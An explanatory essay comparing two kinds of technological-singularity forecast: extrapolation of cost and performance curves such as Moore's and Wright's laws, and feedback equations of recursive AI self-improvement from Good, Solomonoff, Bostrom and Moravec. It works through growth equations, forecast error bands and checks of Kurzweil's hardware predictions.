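# Recursive intelligence growth and exponential trend extrapolation: two kinds of singularity forecast

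## Two kinds of forecast that share the name singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines more intelligent than people change the speed or direction of technological progress in a way that breaks with all earlier history. Writers have forecast one since the mid-twentieth century, using two different kinds of reasoning.

Some forecasters use trend extrapolation, extending a curve fitted to past data without modelling what causes the growth. The usual curve is the falling price of computation, and the forecaster reads off the year in which it crosses some level that seems to matter, such as the computing power of a human brain. Others reason from a feedback model, in which the rate of AI progress depends on the level AI has already reached. Better AI does better research, which yields still better AI. Under the right conditions, the result is an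 intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI capability.

Both groups talk about acceleration and call the outcome the singularity, so it is easy to take evidence for one forecast as evidence for the other.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the shape of a curve

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional change per unit of time. A bank account that pays 1% a year has the same growth rate whether it holds ten pounds or ten million, although the larger balance earns far more interest. Steady growth can also be described by its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, written by the computer scientist Ed Felten for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives doubling times of about 70 years for the 1% account, about 23 years for an economy growing at 3%, and 18 months for computing capacity under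 one common version of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips improve by a constant factor every year or two. At the 18-month rate, capacity doubles 33 times in fifty years, roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

Growth at a constant rate is exponential. On ordinary axes, an exponential curve is hard to read because it stays near the bottom for a long time and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which every equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, for example from 1 to 10 to 100. A quantity that grows tenfold each decade climbs one of these steps per decade, so its graph is a straight line whose steepness represents the growth rate. Straight lines are easy to extend, which explains much of the appeal of trend extrapolation. If the graph bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate itself is rising. Growth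 is super-exponential if its rate keeps rising so that it eventually overtakes every exponential.

The table follows four invented quantities that all start at 1 and all reach 2 after ten years.

| Kind of growth | Growth rate | Doubling time | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | falls | lengthens | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exponential | constant | constant | 2 | 4 | 8 |
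| Double-exponential | itself grows exponentially | shrinks, but never to zero | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| Hyperbolic | rises in step with the quantity | halves with every doubling | 2 | infinite | none |

In the hyperbolic row, the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on. This endless series of intervals adds up to only twenty years, so the quantity passes every finite level before year twenty. The double-exponential quantity also keeps speeding up, but it has a finite value on every date.

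After five years, the four quantities are all between 1.33 and 1.5. Noise in real measurements could easily hide a gap of that size. Fifteen years later, one of them has reached 3 and another has gone to infinity. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every past observation and still make very different predictions, depending on what they think is producing the curve.

### Good's argument and Kurzweil's curves

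The feedback kind of forecast goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

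This argument is not based on a data series. An earlier version, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), published three years earlier, is just as informal. Good suggested that if one could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the money, and that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. One would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and prefaced the date with "for what it is worth".

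The missed 1978 date does little damage to the argument, because the date never came from it. But the miss does show the argument's limited use for forecasting, since a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be or how long the improvement will take. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the improvements could continue forever and still add up to no more than twice the first. Good considered a related obstacle, a possible ceiling on machine intelligence, and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. His contemporary B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that a machine with human intelligence was pointless when the usual method of making human brains was cheaper. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. The intelligence explosion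 depends on guesses like this one about returns on investment.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is the best-known extrapolator. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line even on ordinary axes. They assume the pace of the last few years will hold for the next fifty, so their forecasts are far too low. His remedy is to plot the long record and extend the curve. His most famous dates, 2029 for an AI able to do everything a human can and 2045 for the singularity, appear in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) alongside the exponential law on which he bases his case.

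The two lineages overlap somewhat. Kurzweil also gives a causal account, in which the methods produced at one stage of technology help to create the next stage, and success attracts money. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) classifies his law under both accelerating change and self-improving technology. Kurzweil still belongs among the extrapolators because he takes his dates from the curve and uses the feedback to explain why the curve should continue.

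### Vinge's barrier, and two meanings of a word

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined both lines of thought. In *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) named four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve. Vinge used that trend to estimate that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He expected Good's loop to follow, with superhuman minds speeding up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale.

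Vinge also claimed that forecasting stops working at that point. He wrote that "our old models must be discarded" and reported that science-fiction writers, whose work depends on careful extrapolation, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In an earlier passage, reproduced by Singularity Weblog, he compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He added that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

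The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to critique Vinge's idea, and thirteen responded (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In the discussion that followed, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is a much milder claim than an absolute barrier to forecasting. It is also easier to defend, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without understanding the steps that lead to it, as when a spectator who cannot foresee a single move by a strong chess program still forecasts that it will win.

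The metaphor predates Vinge. He quotes *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and the approach of "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Both uses of the word refer to a break in history, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind rather than superhuman minds.

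In mathematics, the word has a narrower meaning: a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, typically because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Growth is singular if it passes every finite level before some finite date. The hyperbolic row of the table is an example, with its singularity at year twenty. An exponential curve has no singularity. It also has no special date at which it turns steep, because the apparent corner moves whenever someone rescales the axes.

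Kurzweil calls the singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history" but grants in the same essay that growth rates stay finite throughout. The rupture exists for people who can no longer keep up. In an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he examined equations that do reach infinity but set them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. A historical break need not involve acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises linearly from far below the human level, and people barely notice until it crosses the narrow human range and surpasses them.

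Felten, who calls himself a singularity skeptic, begins by saying that he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. That is fair, but it barely weakens singularity forecasts, because hardly anyone defends the literal version. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and found few if any believers in the one that involves infinite progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which studies the mathematics of singular growth in detail, also says that researchers expect the equations to stop matching reality before growth becomes infinite. Physicists similarly treat singularities in theories of gravity as signs of where a theory stops working. Even if a hyperbolic curve held for only a few years, AI could still advance by many orders of magnitude in that time.

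### Three schools and the year 2099

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing several distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated the ideas into three schools and gave each a moderate core claim and a strong claim.

Accelerating change is the school of Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

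The event horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that a future with better minds will differ in kind from anything new gadgets could bring. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart as it is.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one initial improvement leads to about ten in total before the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the process keeps growing until something external limits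 it. Yudkowsky expects intelligence to rise at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, though not necessarily along a smooth curve, and to reach superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

The core claims are compatible and support one another. If change accelerates, technology that can improve on human minds should come sooner than intuition suggests. If minds make technology, improving them makes the result strange and also creates a feedback loop, in which better minds make better technology for improving minds.

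The strong claims are harder to combine, as Yudkowsky's example shows. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim that nobody can predict a world run by such minds. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim that progress will leave the old curve once those minds take over the work. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also fit together badly, because a confident account of how the explosion will unfold is a prediction about what lies beyond Vinge's event horizon.

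An example with invented numbers illustrates the second conflict. Suppose chip performance doubles every two years and AI takes over chip design in 2045. Extrapolating the trend gives 27 more doublings by 2099, a factor of about 134 million. If the AI designers work ten times as fast as the human engineers did and nothing else holds them up, those 27 doublings take less than five and a half years, so around 2050 chips reach the performance that the trend predicts for 2099. This calculation leaves out possible feedback, in which each faster chip speeds up the designers again.

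Extrapolating a trend assumes that the process behind it will keep working as it did before, including its usual pace of improvement. Engineers acquired better design software over the decades of Moore's law, for example, and a fitted curve accounts for such changes as long as they continue at about the same pace. It cannot account for a new cause that has no counterpart in the past data. In a feedback model, such a cause appears when machines do the research, and the past growth rate no longer applies from then on.

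Progress could also fall below the trend. Vinge imagined a future without a singularity, in which hardware performance levels off because people fail to automate the design work needed to keep improving it. So a forecast that includes feedback can be higher or lower than the extrapolated trend, depending on how much automated research achieves.

Sandberg observes that fitting a curve to history assumes the singularity will come out of some large process already under way, so historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's forecasts do assume such a process, so the same data can support or undermine them much more strongly.

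## How exponential trend extrapolation works

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster first has to choose what to measure. Moore's law, in its original form, describes the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil preferred the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, because this also reflects cleverer chip designs and could keep rising after the end of Moore's law, which he expected by 2019. A good measure means the same thing at the start and end of the record, as a kilowatt-hour of electricity does. A series of television prices is a worse measure because it misses the enormous improvement in the sets.

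### From a price record to a forecast

The forecaster takes the logarithm of each value, fits a straight line and extends it to the date of interest. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked through an example for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the preceding 33 years, the natural logarithm of the price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, which means the price fell by slightly under 10% a year. At that rate, the logarithm would fall by another 1.7 over the 17 years to 2030. Raising e to the power of −1.7 gives 0.18, so the forecast price is 18% of $0.82, or about 15 cents per watt.

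The average yearly change depends only on the first and last prices, because the prices between them cancel out when the changes are added up. An unusual price at either end therefore changes the slope of the line. Many forecasters instead use regression, which fits the line as closely as possible to all the points. The two methods differ most after an unusual year. A regression forecast starts from the fitted line, as if the price were about to return to it, whereas Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price and treat its departure from the trend as permanent. They found their method more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

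Their version also comes with an error band. Suppose each year's change equals the average change plus a random shock, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. If the forecaster estimated the average from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, in logarithms, is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets accounts for the unpredictable shocks that each further year brings. The τ²/m accounts for error in the estimated slope, which affects the forecast more the further ahead it extends. The slope error contributes less than the shocks until the forecast extends as many years ahead as there are years of data, so it overtakes them after 33 years with 33 years of data, but after only five years with five.

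For solar modules, K was 0.15. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, which widens the band. Their full formula and parameters give these forecasts:

| Year | Central forecast, per watt | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Each limit differs from the central forecast by a factor of about 1.4 after one year and nearly 8 after seventeen years. Even after three decades of falling prices, the forecast gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

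### The effort behind a straight line

This calculation has no term for engineers, factories or subsidies, though keeping up the old pace may take more and more of them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how many more researchers it took to sustain Moore's law.

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Bloom and fellow economists treated this steady growth of 35% a year as the output of semiconductor research. For the input, they added up the research spending of some forty chip companies and equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold, so research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, transistor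 counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

The factor depends on which research is counted. It drops to 8 if each company's budget is weighted by the semiconductor share of its patents, and rises to 26 under a broader definition. For Intel alone it is about 350, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Leaving out companies that have since disappeared would exaggerate the decline, so Bloom and colleagues included early firms such as Fairchild.

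Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, objected to the word "harder" in its title. Twenty-five doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did. There is no obvious reason to expect the same number of researchers to achieve that. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The dispute hardly matters to a trend forecaster, because on either reading it took eighteen times the effort to keep density growing at the same rate.

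If the number of researchers stopped growing, transistor counts would take longer to double. At the measured rate, research productivity halves about every ten years, or every five doublings. A rough calculation can assume that the doublings themselves cause this decline, rather than the passing years. With a fixed number of researchers, the next doubling would still take two years, but the sixth would take nearly four and the eleventh nearly eight. Ten doublings would take about forty years instead of twenty, and a forecaster who looked only at past transistor counts would have no warning of the slowdown.

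### Extrapolating in production instead of time

Wright's law adds one of the inputs to the forecast, cumulative production, which is the total number of units ever made. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs in 1936, proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. People usually explain this as learning by doing. Forecasters plot the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative production and extend the line. Researchers in this field use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls exponentially with time.

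The two laws, one relating cost to time and the other to cumulative production, often give the same forecast. The estimates in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) imply that solar modules became 23% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which took about 2.2 years. That is a change of −0.12 a year in the logarithm of cost, and fitting the same 41-year record against time also gives −0.12. When cumulative production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, so a forecaster can't tell from the record whether costs fell because of production or the passage of time.

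The two forecasts differ when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, modules would still become 70% cheaper over the next ten years under Moore's law, but only 45% cheaper under Wright's law. A government can't use Moore's law to predict whether buying panels will lower their price. It can use Wright's law if production really does cause the savings, but some of the causation may run the other way, since lower prices also raise sales.

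*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used American military production in the Second World War to separate the effects of production and time on costs. The war largely determined demand, whatever the price. According to a summary by INET Oxford, the economics institute where Lafond presented the work, output first rose and then declined, so production and time no longer moved together. Production and time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, so a trend based on time alone leaves out the effect of production.

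Using Wright's law to forecast costs over time also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 analysis of space launch, projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, assuming that payload to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025. Around 2010, costs also began to fall faster with each doubling of payload, so an analyst who fitted Wright's law before then would have underestimated the later decline per doubling.

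### How well the rules have forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data from before some past date and checking its forecasts against what happened later. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. Every rule's errors grew as it forecast further ahead. Their forecast for solar electricity, made from data ending in 2009, had an expected error of a factor of 2 for 2020 and more than 5 for 2030.

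The choice of rule made little difference to the errors, which varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. One formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Farmer and Lafond tested whether a forecaster can know in advance how large the errors will be. For 53 technologies, they fitted the slope to six years of prices at a time and made every possible forecast up to twenty years ahead, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. They tuned the allowance to match the errors, which makes the agreement less impressive, but a single value worked for almost all distances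 from one to twenty years.

The test somewhat favors extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, for showing no statistically significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster working at an earlier date could not have known which trends would fail. Even among the remaining technologies, progress more than about eleven years ahead tended to be slower than forecast. Technologies that improved quickly also improved more erratically, so forecasts for computing need wider error ranges than forecasts for milk prices.

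Lafond and colleagues compared forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law for 51 products. They gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, yet its forecasts were only slightly better. They note that a 2008 test by Alberth found Wright's law far better, but their own results agree with those of Nagy and colleagues.

### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar computer

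Kurzweil's hardware forecasts reach much further. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he fitted a double-exponential curve to twentieth-century computers. He wrote that performance per dollar had doubled every three years early in the century and was doubling every year by 2005. Extrapolating the curve, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, around 2023. One cent would buy as much around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, enough for ten billion brains.

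Whether the 2023 forecast came close depends on what counts as a calculation. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and AI training typically uses the short ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts 32-bit operations, a standard and fairly demanding kind. It uses the theoretical peak speed of graphics processors, the chips that run much of AI, and their purchase price in 2024 dollars, leaving out electricity and cooling. A chart by Ponce in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* shows that the best chip of 2022 in this series delivered just over 5×10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar, or about 5×10¹³ for $1,000. On this count, Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of about 200.

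Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures performance in bit-operations, a unit more favorable to Kurzweil's forecast. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so one 8-bit operation counts as eight. In early 2023, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought an average of 5.6×10¹⁴ bit-operations per second, about one-eighteenth of what he forecast. By the end of 2025, the average had risen to 1.4×10¹⁵, and the best-value chip, Google's TPU v6e, reached 3.6×10¹⁵. Even on this most generous count, the best chip was still short by a factor of almost three, nearly three years after the forecast fell due. Inflation since 2005 is too small to close the gap. According to the newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own data also fell short in 2023, by two orders of magnitude.

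The curve was close at first. For 2008 it gives about 3×10¹¹ calculations per second for $1,000, and the best graphics processor of that year reached 5×10¹¹ in 32-bit arithmetic. Over the next fourteen years, the curve rises about 16,000-fold, while the chips improved about 100-fold. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking below a year. A study by Epoch AI estimated the actual doubling time at 2.1 years for machine-learning processors and 2.5 years for graphics processors in general. For AI chips bought since 2023, it has been 1.7 years.

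Kurzweil gave single years without ranges. The Farmer and Lafond formula can roughly indicate what a range might have been. With the historical noise in transistor costs, it gives a 95% band of about a factor of 30 either way after eighteen years. The 18-fold shortfall in bit-operations would fall inside that band, but the 200-fold shortfall in 32-bit operations would fall well outside it.

A difference of months in the doubling time can move distant dates by decades. If Epoch's recent trend of 49% a year continued, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second around the end of 2030 and 10²⁶ in the late 2080s. Epoch's 90% range for the growth rate, from 36% to 66% a year, puts the date for 10²⁶ between about 2075 and about 2107, even without future shocks.

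### Short range and steady causes

Over a few years, few methods forecast costs better than extending a straight line. Research budgets, workforces and factories change slowly, so their recent effect on costs is a good guide to their effect next year. A causal model has to estimate each influence separately, and ten or twenty annual prices are seldom enough for that. Lafond and colleagues point out that fitting more than one parameter to such short records often makes forecasts worse. Expert judgement can also fail. Farmer and Lafond recall that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

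A causal model is worth building when an important cause changes and the forecaster has some idea how, as with the sudden slowdown in solar production or a freeze on hiring chip researchers. Causes can also change in ways that speed up progress. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than any constant exponential over very long spans, and they suggest that Moore's law may hold only for fifty years or less. A constant exponential fitted to the computers of the 1930s would have badly underestimated those of the 1990s. Kurzweil's date of 2049 was 44 years away when he published it, more than twice the longest range that Farmer and Lafond tested.

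Automated research would greatly change what drives a trend. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the research effort behind Moore's law grew by nearly 7% a year, just enough to offset the fall in research productivity. If AI systems took over the work and their effective number grew by 50% a year, the trend line would bend upwards. How sharply would depend on how much harder each further doubling became, which a forecaster can't learn from the slope of the old line.

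## The feedback equation and the curves it produces

Automated research would bend a trend line more or less sharply depending on how a system's level, A, affects its own rate of improvement. A could stand for the efficiency of AI software, the computing power a dollar buys, or the amount of research all the world's AI systems can do in a day. If a fixed human workforce adds to A at a steady pace, the graph of A is a straight line.

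Feedback begins when the gains from work are reinvested in it. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with a bond that pays $500 a year. An owner who spends the payments collects $500 every year, but one who uses them to buy more bonds also earns interest on the interest, so the income grows exponentially. This growth follows the equation dA/dt = kA, where A is the income, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant.

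Research need not respond in such exact proportion. Doubling A might more than double the speed of improvement, or less than double it. Raising A to a power allows for both:

dA/dt = kA^p

The power p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 0.5, 2 if p is 1 and 4 if p is 2. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1 and rises if p is above 1.

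### Solving the equation

To find A at any date, move everything involving A to one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and add up both sides from the starting level A₀ at time zero. If p is exactly 1, the result is the exponential A₀e^(kt). For any other p, it is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)).

When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises as a power of time. At p = 0.5, growth is quadratic. These curves speed up or slow down gently, and every exponential eventually overtakes them.

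With p above 1, the factor 1−p is negative, so the bracket shrinks as time passes. The outer power is also negative, so A goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at

t* = 1 / [(p−1)kA₀^(p−1)].

The term kA₀^(p−1) is the growth rate at the start, so the time left before the singularity is 1/(p−1) divided by the present growth rate. For a quantity now growing at 35% a year, as transistor counts did, the singularity would be less than three years away if p were 2, about 29 years away if p were 1.1, and nearly 290 years away if p were 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he observed that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

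The table shows four curves with k = 1 and a starting level of 1. For p = 1.1, the formula reduces to (10/(10−t))^10.

| Growth exponent | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | about 8,100 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | none | none | none |

At t = 1, the curves for exponents of 1 and 1.1 differ by about 5%, a third of the random shock to solar prices in a typical year. Suppose a forecaster measures the 1.1 curve at t = 0 and t = 1 and assumes it is exponential. The forecaster would calculate a growth rate of about 1.05, compared with 1 for the curve with exponent 1, and predict a value of about 13,000 at t = 9, which is too low by a factor of more than 700,000.

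An observer could look for shrinking doubling times instead. On the 1.1 curve, each doubling takes 6.7% less time than the one before, which is hard to detect until there have been many doublings. By t = 5, after ten doublings, the growth rate has doubled and the two curves differ by a factor of seven, but half of the time to the singularity has already passed.

### Solomonoff's computer scientists

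Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, applied this kind of feedback to computer science itself. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a date when machines could do the work of computer scientists and their combined capacity would be added to that of the human profession. Let c be the size of the whole community, which starts at 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

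dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

By the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money buys machines. By the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of people and machines working on it. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that a community of size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace he assumed for his own time. A community of size 2 would take two years. The two equations combine into one:

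dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and the growth exponent is close to 2. The community becomes infinite for any positive budget. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years if a year's spending at starting prices bought as much capacity as the whole human profession. It would take 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth. An exact solution gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop.

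Solomonoff also estimated what the scenario would cost. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so the ten thousand machines he assumed would match the profession would have cost 100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost 100 million. With spending of ten million a year from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about eleven years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those eleven years.

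He saw that the weak point was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling exponentially. Engineers had sustained the fall by moving from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His feedback model therefore contains a trend extrapolation. It also assumes that every doubling of computing power takes the same number of researcher-years, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law took ever more researchers.

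Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simpler version of Solomonoff's idea. If AI systems do all the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so computing power becomes infinite after four years. This is the feedback equation with p = 2.

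Yudkowsky had put forward the same series on Extropians, a futurist mailing list. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness and asked for a more detailed argument that it would keep doubling. Yudkowsky (1998) later explained that the series was meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He wrote that nothing justified extending the doublings for ever, and that the series also left out gains in intelligence as opposed to speed.

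### Bostrom and the resistance to improvement

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, replaced the fixed effort per doubling with a quantity that can vary. He defined the rate at which intelligence rises as optimisation power, the effort going into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. At first, human developers supply most of the effort. At the crossover, the system begins to supply more than everyone else combined.

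Bostrom worked through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and the AI puts all its intelligence, I, into improving itself. The speed of improvement is then proportional to I, so growth is exponential. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be as short as seconds in some scenarios, but it would stay constant as the AI improved.

The second case starts from a trend. Suppose a constant outside effort, c, has been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months. Constant effort can sustain exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, as 1/I. Suppose it keeps falling this way as the AI joins in. Total effort is now c + I, so

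dI/dt = (c + I)I.

After the crossover, where I equals c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capacity reaches a thousand times its crossover level within 17.9 months, and the singularity comes at 18 months, exactly one doubling time of the old trend.

Both cases contain feedback, but only the second explodes. Its extra factor of I comes from falling recalcitrance, so the argument depends on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might fall around the human level. For instance, an AI that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries within weeks, and its owners could buy it more hardware. In a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a participant replied that developers would probably have used such easy gains before reaching human level. Language models are evidence for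 this, since developers train them on much of the web from the start.

The trend also needs correcting for growth in research effort. If effort rose 18-fold while transistor counts doubled every two years for 43 years, recalcitrance fell roughly as I^(−0.8) instead of I^(−1). In Bostrom's equation, that lowers the eventual growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a singularity. But the calculation treats transistor counts as a measure of intelligence, and Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky also applies to it.

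A system can also be useful to its developers and still be far from the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect too small for anyone to notice.

### Moravec's singularity and Kurzweil's exponential

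Moravec reached the equation in Bostrom's second case fifteen years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. For example, a better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, and a better circuit might double the number of logic gates that fit in a given space. If W is the world's knowledge and V is computer speed, then V = e^W.

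When people do all the research at a steady pace, knowledge W rises linearly and computer speed V grows exponentially, as in an ordinary Moore's law. When computers do all the research, W grows at a rate equal to V, and V follows the hyperbola −1/t, with a singularity at t = 0. In the case Moravec considered most realistic, people keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V and dV/dt = (1 + V)V, which is Bostrom's equation with c = 1.

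Moravec called the assumption behind these results "surely too optimistic". New knowledge can make old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation. So he weakened the link between knowledge and speed to see when the singularity would disappear. It remained when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or its fourth root. It remained even with V = W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Growth became exponential when he set V = W.

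Hal Finney, in a message quoted by Hanson (1999), objected that the growth of knowledge would not stay proportional to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort. Moravec's weaker cases partly answer this, since they still produce a singularity despite a great deal of such loss. They also show that there would be no singularity if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to W, or more slowly.

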